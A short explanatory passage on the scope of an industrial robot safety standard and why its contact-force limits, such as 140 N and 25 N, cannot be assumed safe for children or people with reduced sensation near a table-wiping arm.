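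The industrial standard excludes medical and healthcare uses, consumer products, and service robots that the public can access. It also excludes hazards that arise when the public or non-working adults can reach the robot. An arm that wipes workbenches may be covered in a closed factory but is not covered in a café or a home.

A designer can't simply scale down the 140 N limit for these people, because there is little evidence for how far to reduce it. A small child may also be too weak to pull free, and a person with little feeling in a hand may not notice that the robot has trapped it. Basing the force cap on what the task requires is safer than using all the force that the standard permits. The wiping arm would work almost as well with the 25 N cap, but nobody has shown that 25 N is harmless to a toddler's fingers, so the arm should not run while a toddler can reach the table.
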